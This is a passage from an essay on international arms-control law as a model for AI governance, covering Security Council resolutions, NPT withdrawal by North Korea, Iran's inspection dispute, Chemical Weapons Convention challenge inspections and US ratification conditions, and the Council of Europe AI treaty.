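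China thus seems willing to lose on trade, but much less willing to lose where it sees its territory or security at stake. It would almost certainly see a limit on its most advanced AI as a security question. Nothing in its statements from 2024 to 2026 suggests that it would let other states set such a limit by majority vote. The United States says openly that it would not, so the two governments are closer on this point than their UN speeches imply.

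### A Council resolution on AI training

The Council could still be useful if the United States and China agreed. They could, for example, settle on a cap on the computing power used in AI training and bring it to the Council as a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540. If it received nine votes and France, Russia and Britain did not veto it, it would bind every other UN member at once. That would reduce the danger Finke describes, in which a state outside a treaty catches up with its members, because no UN member would be legally outside the cap.

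Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity that acts without the lawful authority of any state. A resolution on AI that copied this definition would not cover a company with a government licence, and the most advanced AI developers could easily obtain one. To cover these developers, the resolution would have to limit what states may license.

Other countries would have good reason to repeat Pakistan's objection, since the states with the most advanced AI would be writing the rule for everyone else. This would be especially awkward for China, which told the Council that a few countries should not decide. But China voted for Resolution 1540, and in March 2026 Fu was still urging states to cooperate on non-proliferation (Xinhua, *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation*, 2026).

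Such a resolution would create no new institution, but the two governments might also find it harder to escape than a treaty that let them withdraw on four months' notice. A permanent member can veto a new decision, but it can't cancel an old one on its own. If the resolution had no end date and the United States later wanted to lift the cap, it would need nine votes, and China could veto the repeal. The lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993.

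American law would offer a way round this. In 1971 Congress allowed companies to import chrome from Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, despite Council sanctions that the United States had voted for. A federal appeals court recognised that this broke the country's treaty obligations but held that Congress had the power to do it. The Council took no action against the United States, which could have vetoed any such action. Congress restored the ban in 1977. To make a similar breach over AI less tempting, the two governments could write the resolution so that it lapsed unless the Council renewed it at fixed intervals. Either government could then end the cap by vetoing a renewal.

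## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea's withdrawal

A Security Council resolution can bind states that never agreed to it, but most limits on weapons come from treaties that states choose to join and may leave. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). North Korea is the only party that has announced its withdrawal, and it tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

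### The bargain and the way out

The treaty, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides its parties into two classes. Those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being. The others promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none of their nuclear material goes into bombs. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and every party promises to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

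Article X gives each party a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of those events. (Finke's survey of treaties wrongly gives the period as six months.) Many arms treaties contain a similar supreme-interests clause.

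Kirgis (2003) points out in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that Article X lets a state withdraw if it decides that it faces a threat, whether or not the threat is real. General international law may require the state to decide in good faith, but the treaty doesn't appoint anyone to check that it did.

Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, think the right to withdraw is narrower than it looks. Bunn helped negotiate the treaty. The drafters took most of the withdrawal clause from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, but added that a withdrawing state must notify the Security Council and give its reasons. Brazil complained that these additions limited the right to leave, and the Soviet delegate agreed, citing the Council's responsibility for peace. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council may delay or even forbid a withdrawal that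 threatens the peace. They are probably right about the Council's powers, but those powers come from the UN Charter and would exist without Article X, which adds only three months' warning.

Article X also provided that after 25 years a majority of the parties would decide how much longer the treaty should last. In 1995 they made it permanent. A state that had joined for a limited period could thus have become party to a permanent treaty against its wishes, and its only remedy would have been to withdraw.

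### North Korea leaves twice

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, recounts what followed. North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992, nearly five years late. It then declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990, but the IAEA inspectors' chemical analysis suggested several operations. American satellite images also showed two undeclared buildings of a type used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had planted trees to try to hide the buildings.

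When the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the buildings, North Korea replied that they were military sites. On 12 March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal under Article X. It cited an American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand, which it said rested on intelligence fabricated by the United States. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, which voted on 11 May only to "invite" it to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, most of the Council had been ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China would not agree. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend it.

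North Korea and the IAEA then disagreed about what the suspension meant. *Communication dated 20 April 1994 received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), a North Korean memorandum circulated by the IAEA, claimed a "unique status" in which the country's safeguards agreement no longer really applied. North Korea would let inspectors service their cameras and seals, but not investigate how much plutonium it had previously made. The IAEA insisted that the whole agreement remained in force. That October, the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States, set the dispute aside. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors worth about $4 billion.

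The deal collapsed in late 2002. American officials said North Korea had admitted to a programme for enriching uranium for weapons, and the oil deliveries stopped. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that North Korea began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later. On 10 January 2003 the government declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal, in a statement printed in Acronym's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. It argued that it had served all but the last day of its notice in 1993 and did not need to give any more. It also said it did not intend to produce nuclear weapons.

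### Was the withdrawal valid?

North Korea's claim that it had only one day of notice left to serve is weak. The notice period exists to give other governments time to respond to a withdrawal, and reviving an old notice after almost ten years left them one day. North Korea had also promised in the Agreed Framework to remain a party to the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with a withdrawal that was always one day from completion.

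The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, replied at once that withdrawal takes three months. But if the January statement counted as a new notice, that period ended in April 2003. VOA reported at the time that Japan still considered North Korea bound because it had not followed the proper procedure. Kirgis was less sure that a faulty notice makes a withdrawal invalid. He reads the three-month requirement as a promise, and a state that breaks it may owe compensation for any harm but has still left the treaty.

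Other governments object that North Korea was already violating the treaty when it left. Germany proposed in 2004 that a state in violation should not be able to withdraw, which suggests that the existing text did not clearly prevent such a withdrawal. The parties have avoided ruling on whether North Korea is still a member. At a meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates didn't have to decide.

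North Korea most likely left the treaty by April 2003. Governments that deny this worry that a state could otherwise violate the treaty and escape responsibility by leaving. But under the general law of treaties, a state remains responsible after it leaves for violations it committed as a member, so these governments could accept the withdrawal without excusing the violations.

### Bound again by the Security Council

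Kirgis noted in January 2003 that the Security Council could act against North Korea even if its withdrawal was lawful. The Council did nothing for more than three years, largely because China preferred negotiations. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. It demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty, according to the Nautilus Institute's *full text of united nations security council measure 1718*. The wording suits both sides of the legal dispute, since the demand to return implies that North Korea had left, while the demand to retract its announcement allows for the view that it had not. The Council also decided that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons and meet the obligations of the treaty's parties. It banned trade with the country in heavy weapons,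 nuclear technology and luxury goods.

North Korea had used its right to leave the treaty, and nobody had physically stopped it. But it now had much the same duties as before, because it was still a member of the United Nations. A right to leave therefore protects a state less than the exit argument suggests, since leaving a treaty ends only that treaty's authority. This would matter less to the United States or China if either left an AI treaty, because each could veto any Security Council attempt to reimpose the treaty's terms.

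The resolution did not get North Korea to disarm. The country has since tested five more nuclear weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions. The sanctions have still made leaving the treaty expensive. This weakens Ahlström's conclusion in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, written before the 2006 test, that North Korea had suffered no negative consequences for leaving.

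### Should a state keep what it gained as a member?

A state can use its membership in the treaty to acquire nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, then leave and use the same technology to make weapons. Bunn and Rhinelander describe several proposals to prevent this. France suggested in 2004 that the Security Council could forbid a departing state to use nuclear materials, facilities or technology it had obtained from others as a member, and that the state should return them. Germany wanted such equipment and know-how to remain under IAEA safeguards forever. A group of experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities proposed keeping safeguards on everything nuclear that the state possessed on the day it left, including facilities it had built itself.

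North Korea's plutonium came from a reactor it had built itself, copying a published British design, and its uranium probably came largely from its own mines. The Soviet Union had provided a research reactor and trained North Korean scientists, but mostly before North Korea joined the treaty. A rule about imported goods would therefore have taken little from North Korea, and no rule could have undone its scientists' training. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty. Members could demand the return of chips they had supplied, but not of research methods, and they would have trouble proving that a departing state had kept no copy of a jointly developed model.

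In 2009 the Council adopted a mild version of these ideas in Resolution 1887, which encouraged, but did not require, exporters to reserve the right to demand nuclear goods back from a state that left its safeguards agreement. Withdrawal was on the agenda again at the treaty's review conference in New York in April and May 2026, which ended without an agreed document. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this mainly to a dispute over a paragraph on Iran.

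### Iran stays in but keeps the inspectors out

Iran is a party to the treaty and has long denied wanting nuclear weapons. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It has since occasionally let inspectors visit undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for violating its safeguards obligations. Russia and China voted against, so action by the Council is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

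Later that month an Iranian member of parliament introduced an urgent bill to leave the treaty, arguing that membership only harmed the country. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the parliament's national security committee, said that Iran would not withdraw, on instructions from higher officials. According to the Egyptian newspaper Veto, he thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even discussing the subject could be damaging. By 15 November a senior member was calling withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to the state broadcaster Press TV's report *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

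Iran's government has been more cautious. In November it told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but that it was firmly committed to resuming its safeguards obligations when conditions allowed (The New Indian Express, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). As of 19 November, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

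Ardestani's remark points to a problem with notice periods. The three months' notice meant to allow time for talks also gives other states time to attack. A government that fears an attack has a reason to stay in the treaty while refusing inspections and threatening to leave. Leaving would also remove only one legal basis for objecting to Iran's nuclear programme. The Council's earlier resolutions against Iran would remain, at least for governments that accept that they came back into force in 2025.

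### How often states leave treaties

Leaving a treaty is more common than North Korea's example might suggest. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Many were routine, as when a state left an old labour convention because it had joined the replacement. Withdrawals were still few compared with the memberships that states kept.

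The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which is short by international standards. Finke places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile, using data on 86 agreements from *Exit, No Exit* (2010), a study of withdrawal clauses by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau. The best-known recent departures from other arms treaties all required six months' notice.

| Treaty | Who left | Main stated reason | What followed |
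|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles | United States, 2002 | Possible missile attacks by terrorists or hostile smaller states | Russia dropped another arms treaty, START II, the next day |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles | United States, 2019 | A Russian missile that violated the treaty | The United States tested a formerly banned type within three weeks |
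| Landmine convention, 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which gave notice in 2025 | The military threat from Russia | All five may again make and lay such mines |

Ahlström compares the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty with North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. The United States left because it planned to build defences that the treaty forbade, while North Korea had already broken its promises. He finds neither government's reasons persuasive and concludes that having to state them did not restrain either government. Even so, the American exit was more orderly, because Russia had six months' notice and could prepare.

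In two of these cases, the departing states also worried about a country the treaty did not bind. Russia had never joined the landmine convention. American officials complained that China, which was not in the INF Treaty, was free to build the missiles the United States had given up. Finke has the same worry about outsiders to an AI treaty.

### Do exit clauses help or harm?

Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to insurance. Governments can't foresee how a treaty will affect them in twenty years, so they join more readily, and accept stricter obligations, if they can leave when things go badly. The NPT offers some support for this. It required most of the world's states to forgo nuclear weapons and admit foreign inspectors, and nearly all of them agreed. Even North Korea's membership was useful for a time, since without it the inspectors who discovered the country's undeclared plutonium would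 not have been there.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Article X. Almost every modern arms treaty has a similar withdrawal clause, so there are few treaties without one to compare. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause and more than 170 parties, but its enforcement is weak, which may be why governments do not feel they need a way out.

The objection to withdrawal clauses is that they let states leave when the treaty is most needed. Under Article X, a government that badly wants nuclear weapons decides for itself whether it may leave. Ahlström worried that the exits of 2002 and 2003 would make later ones easier. The departures from the landmine treaty are consistent with that concern, since all five states gave notice within about two months.

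But taking away the right to leave does not solve the problem. In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the human rights covenant. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not do so without the consent of every other party, and North Korea later resumed submitting reports. It formally remained a party but did not become any less repressive.

As a compromise, the landmine convention requires a state that is at war when its notice of withdrawal expires to stay until the war ends. Ukraine has been fighting a Russian invasion, so it could not leave with its neighbours. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension, and several other parties objected. The wartime rule kept Ukraine legally in the convention but did not secure its compliance.

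Finke would omit a withdrawal clause from an AI treaty if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. But by his own account, that treaty let any party end it on two years' notice once about fourteen years had passed, and Japan did so. The treaty is therefore better evidence for setting a fixed minimum term than for omitting a withdrawal clause.

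The harm an exit does to the remaining members depends on how quickly the departing state can get what the treaty denied it. The United States took about two years after leaving the ABM Treaty to install its first few long-range interceptors, which could not have stopped a large Russian attack. North Korea already had some 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage when it left the NPT, which had allowed it to keep them as long as inspectors could monitor them. Within a year of leaving, it said it had extracted plutonium from all of them. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if it let members keep very large data centres for permitted work.

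## The Chemical Weapons Convention: foreign inspectors and domestic law

A withdrawal clause lets a state leave an arms treaty, but a state that stays may have to let foreign inspectors into its factories and military bases, which affects its internal sovereignty. Few treaties affect internal sovereignty more than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997. Its 193 members promise never to make, keep or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. They may leave on 90 days' notice under a supreme-interests clause like the NPT's, but none has.

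### How the inspections work

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that members keep these promises. Each member declares any chemical weapons it has and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The Convention lists the chemicals in three schedules, and a fourth category covers other chemical plants, according to *Chemical Industry Inspections* by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Schedule 1 includes the nerve agent sarin, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that industry now uses to make plastics.

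Routine inspections compare these declarations with what is on the site. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, and describes the routine ones as cooperative. Routine inspections would not find a hidden weapons plant, because a state that is hiding one will not declare it.

To close that gap, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* lets any member request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any place in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, on which 41 members sit, can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. That takes 31 votes, and neither of the two states involved may take part. The United States therefore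 has no veto here. (The draft AI treaty in If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* copies the OPCW's structure but reverses this rule, so that a challenge inspection needs a majority's approval.)

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable:

1. The host state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. None of them may be a citizen of the host or of the state that made the request.
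2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. Within 36 hours, it must take the inspectors to the edge of the site, where they can watch the exits and sample the air and soil.
4. If the host disputes where the edge should be, the two sides have up to 72 hours to negotiate.
5. Within 108 hours of their arrival, the inspectors must get inside.

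Once inside, inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see, a procedure called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It must allow the "greatest degree of access" its constitution permits, and it may protect its national security, but it may not use its constitution or national security to hide a violation. If it keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the object is harmless.

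No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, though the OPCW completed a trial one in the United States in 2001. The American government has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention without requesting a challenge inspection. Accusers may hesitate because they must give the grounds for their suspicion, which could expose their intelligence sources, and because a search that found nothing would seem to clear the accused.

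*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018. Instead, they bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. Syria might well have obstructed the inspectors, but that would have been evidence against it. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but the longer members go without requesting one, the more hostile the first request will look.

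### The Senate debate of 1997

The United States signed the Convention in 1993, but ratification needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. President Clinton's administration withdrew the treaty from a planned vote in September 1996 because too few senators supported it. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, then held the treaty back. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Helms Plans To Use Chemical-Arms Ban As Bargaining Chip* (1997), he wanted the Senate to deal first with Republican priorities such as reform of the United Nations.

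When the debate opened on 23 April 1997, Helms raised the sovereignty objection (Congressional Record, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). He warned that inspectors from China and Iran could "descend upon American businesses", question employees and take trade secrets and chemical samples whenever they liked, whereas an American police officer would need a warrant. He also asked since when Belgium, Luxembourg, France and Bangladesh had dictated American security policy. The conservative Eagle Forum (1997) added that inspectors could demand entry even to private homes.

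The Eagle Forum was right that the Convention exempts no type of building. But Helms exaggerated what inspectors could do once they arrived, since managed access lets the host protect trade secrets and the United States may reject individual inspectors in advance. His complaint that nobody could verify the treaty was stronger, because the Senate's resolution recorded that American intelligence agencies had a "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance.

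Joe Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the question was how much verification American security required, not whether verification was perfect. He added that, as far as he knew, Helms had never voted for an arms control agreement, including one that Ronald Reagan had negotiated. Another supporter of the convention conceded in a speech in the Congressional Record that international nuclear inspections had been an "unheard of compromise of traditional sovereignty". The speaker thought it had been worthwhile, because only around ten countries had nuclear weapons or were close to having them, and nobody had used one since 1945.

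That concession answers Helms better than denying that inspections intrude. The United States was also already destroying its chemical weapons, as Helms said, so it would give up few weapons it wanted to keep and in return gain a right to inspect other countries.

On 24 April the Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26, seven more than necessary. It attached 28 conditions that Helms, Biden and the administration had negotiated, though Helms still voted against the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters removed five "killer" conditions that would have kept the president from ratifying. One would have barred inspectors from countries such as China and Iran.

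### The conditions and the President's power to refuse

The Convention forbids reservations, which are statements that a state accepts only part of a treaty. The U.S. Senate (1997) called its terms for approving the Convention "conditions" and addressed them to the president, but several have an effect similar to that of reservations. Under one, nothing in the Convention requires any action that the American constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". Others bar samples collected in the United States from leaving the country, require a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner objects, and cap the American contribution to the OPCW's regular budget at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation.

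In October 1998, Congress passed the law that implements the Convention. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president may deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. Congress also let companies sue the U.S. government if inspectors leaked company secrets, and ordered sanctions of at least ten years against any inspector whose conduct made the government liable.

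Yet the Senate had also required presidents to urgently seek a challenge inspection if they find persuasive evidence that another member is violating the Convention in a way that threatens American security. American law thus lets the United States refuse a procedure that it requires presidents to seek against other members.

### How far the conditions hollow out the promise

| American rule | Does the Convention allow it? | What it could do to an inspection |
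|---|---|---|
| The president may refuse on security grounds | No, a host may restrict access within a site but not refuse the inspection | Stop it altogether |
| A challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant if the owner objects | Largely, since a host may take account of constitutional limits on searches | Delay it, or block it if a judge finds too little evidence |
| Samples must stay in the United States | Doubtful, since the rules provide for analysis at laboratories that the OPCW chooses | Force other states to trust American laboratories |
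| Congress caps the American contribution | No, members owe the share that the OPCW assesses | Leave too little money for inspectors |

The president's power to refuse inspections is the most serious of these. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, written while Congress was still considering the bill, objected that this power "directly contradicts" the American obligation to accept challenge inspections anywhere at any time. That is right, but a president who used it to turn inspectors away would still violate international law, and the OPCW could report the refusal to every other member.

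The warrant rule is easier to defend. Inspectors must be given access within 108 hours, which leaves time to get a warrant, and the Convention's drafters expected constitutional limits on searches. The rule also addresses Helms's complaint about the police officer.

In practice the United States has kept its main promise. It accepted routine inspections, and in 2023 it finished destroying its chemical weapons stockpile of nearly 28,000 tonnes under international supervision. The exceptions have therefore not undermined the Convention as a whole. But they have made the American promise to accept challenge inspections unreliable, and nobody can know how unreliable until another state requests one.

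Funding shortfalls have so far damaged the OPCW more than states' power to refuse inspections. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the organisation lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. It planned to pause operations in December, and its work destroying munitions in Syria was at risk. A month earlier, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) had warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. A large contributor to an AI inspectorate could similarly weaken it by withholding money, without refusing any inspections.

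### Treaties in American courts

EU law has direct effect in member states' courts. American courts are much more cautious about giving treaties direct effect, as the Supreme Court showed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, as a treaty required. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court agreed that the ruling bound the United States under international law. But it held, by six votes to three, that American courts could not enforce the ruling because Congress had passed no law making it enforceable, and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. Texas executed Medellín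 in August 2008, and the International Court later found that this broke its order to delay the execution.

Lawyers call a treaty "non-self-executing" if it needs a statute before domestic courts can enforce it. The United States is still bound to other countries by such a treaty, but the need for a statute gives Congress and the U.S. states the power to put the country in breach. Other countries handle this differently. India's statute on the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, includes a schedule headed "Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law".

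Even when Congress does pass a law, the courts may read it narrowly. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had made her friend pregnant. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 law, which makes it a crime for anyone to use a chemical weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices sided with her. Six of them held that Congress had not clearly meant to reach such a local crime, which states normally punish themselves. They avoided the question of whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. The other three thought the law did cover her conduct, but that applying it to her was unconstitutional.

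*Bond* should be only a small obstacle to an AI treaty, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and a company that trains a large AI model and sells access to it nationwide is plainly engaged in that. *Medellín* is a larger obstacle. If an international council lowered a cap on AI training, an American company could ignore the new limit until Congress enacted it, unless Congress had already made the council's decisions binding.

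### May Congress hand over its power?

Some American writers think that Congress may not make an international body's decisions binding in advance. In *Law Without Nations?* (2005), the political scientist Jeremy Rabkin argues that constitutional government depends on sovereign states because their institutions answer to the people who must obey the law. John Bolton, later President Trump's national security adviser, argued in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000) that each transfer of decisions to international bodies reduced Americans' control over their own government. The law professor John Yoo applied the objection to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. He argued that foreign inspectors exercise government power on American soil without being appointed as the Constitution requires.

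The usual reply, drawn from the *Wimbledon* judgment, is that a state that delegates a power by treaty is using its sovereignty, and can take the power back by leaving the treaty. This is a good answer to the claim that delegation ends a state's independence, but it does not address Rabkin's objection, which is about who inside the state may delegate. The English philosopher John Locke wrote in 1689 that a legislature gets its power from the people and therefore cannot transfer it. The German Constitutional Court's conditions for the Treaty of Lisbon reflect a similar concern.

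The strength of the objection depends on the power in question. OPCW inspectors collect facts and cannot order an American company to do anything, so Yoo's complaint seems overstated. The objection is stronger against a body that writes rules. In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled on an attempt by environmentalists to enforce decisions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty protecting the ozone layer, had made after the United States joined. The judges treated the decisions as political commitments, not enforceable law, partly because treating them as law would have raised constitutional doubts about delegation.

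The Convention offers a partial solution. Its members can add a chemical to the schedules without a formal amendment, as they did in 2019 with the Novichok nerve agents. The Senate responded by requiring the president to notify and consult it about each proposed addition, in time for the United States to object. An AI treaty could similarly delay every change to its cap until Congress has had a chance to reject it. This would answer much of Rabkin's objection, but other members could no longer be sure that the United States would accept a lower cap.

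### The 2018 vote

International bodies can also gain powers after a state has joined. Until 2017, a joint team of the UN and the OPCW identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. That June, it asked the OPCW's members to let the organisation itself identify who had used chemical weapons. They agreed by 82 votes to 24, above the required two-thirds majority. Russia, China, Iran and Syria were among the 24.

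Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the OPCW would need an amendment to the Convention to do so, which any one member can block. Supporters replied that the members already had the power to promote the Convention's aims. I think the supporters had the better legal argument, because the existing rules required inspectors to report anything that might identify the origin of a weapon, though naming a government clearly goes further than that.

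In 2020, the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that this was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. They restored those rights in July 2026, after a new government had replaced Bashar al-Assad's, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

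Russia's veto had protected it in the Security Council, but it had no veto in the OPCW, which gained a power that Russia had never accepted. That power is only to investigate and to name those responsible, however, and Russia could have left but chose to stay. Governments joining an AI inspectorate could insist that any extension of its mandate require their consent. This would protect them from powers they had not agreed to, but it would also let a violator block an investigation of itself.

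### What AI inspectors would see

Chemical inspectors can do much of their work while a host's computers are covered and switched off, but AI inspectors would be there to check the computers.

Chemical inspectors can also learn what they need from a narrow test. A laboratory can report that a soil sample contains no sarin and reveal nothing else about the factory. Finding out what a data centre has been training may require looking at the code, the records of past runs, or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). Anyone who copied the weights would have the model itself, whereas visiting a chemical plant does not give an inspector the plant. Penalties for leaks, such as those in the 1998 law, would not recover a stolen model.

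Timing would also be harder for AI inspections. Nerve agents leave traces that can survive a hasty clean-up, so inspectors may still find evidence even though the Convention lets a host keep them outside for several days. An AI operator could stop a forbidden training run and erase its records in minutes, although it could not hide thousands of chips or a large power supply so quickly.

One response is for inspectors to check quantities instead of contents. They could count chips, measure electricity use, and read tamper-resistant devices that report only how much computing a training run has used. This would be the nearest equivalent to a test for sarin. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are optimistic that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But both sides would have to trust the measuring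 devices, and a rival's inspectors would still work close to valuable secrets.

Military data centres would be the hardest sites to inspect. The same chips can be used to train a forbidden model, analyse satellite images or plan a cyberattack, and even the timing of the work might reveal that an operation was coming. An American president with the power to refuse inspections on security grounds would probably use it there. But if the treaty exempted military sites, either government could move forbidden training to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention could cover military bases because its members had agreed to have no chemical weapons, so an honest government had none to keep secret. Under a cap on AI training, both governments could still legally have military AI, and they would want to keep it secret.

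## AI agreements that states have already accepted

Governments have so far kept most military AI out of their international agreements. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and the European Union's AI Act both exclude it. The United States and China discussed it at Shenzhen in November 2026 but published no agreed text. These cases suggest that obligations on AI get weaker the closer they come to national security, though there is more than one explanation for that.

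### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding on states, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that signed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiations.

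The parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must, for example, assess the risks of AI systems and give people enough information to contest decisions that rely on those systems. A party must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, but it may conclude that no ban is necessary.

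Each government therefore makes nearly all the decisions itself. The parties report to a conference that can make recommendations, but the treaty sets up no court or inspectorate. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. A party may leave at any time on about three months' notice, without giving a reason. It would lose little by leaving, since membership brings no market access, technology or money.

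The negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The American delegation wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to include companies, while the EU wanted it to cover both. Under the compromise, a party must apply the treaty's rules to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it need only "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's aims. When it joins, it declares whether it will apply the treaty's rules to those companies or take other measures, and it may change that declaration later.

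This is a large gap, because private companies train nearly all of the most advanced models. The treaty also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company could probably train a very large model in its own data centre without any party having to apply the treaty to it.

A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. This condition adds little, since states already had to obey international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

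The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after the signing ceremony, no signatory had ratified it. Until a signatory ratifies the treaty or makes clear that it won't, its only duty under general treaty law is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States looks unlikely to ratify it while its administration opposes global governance of AI.

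### The EU's AI Act

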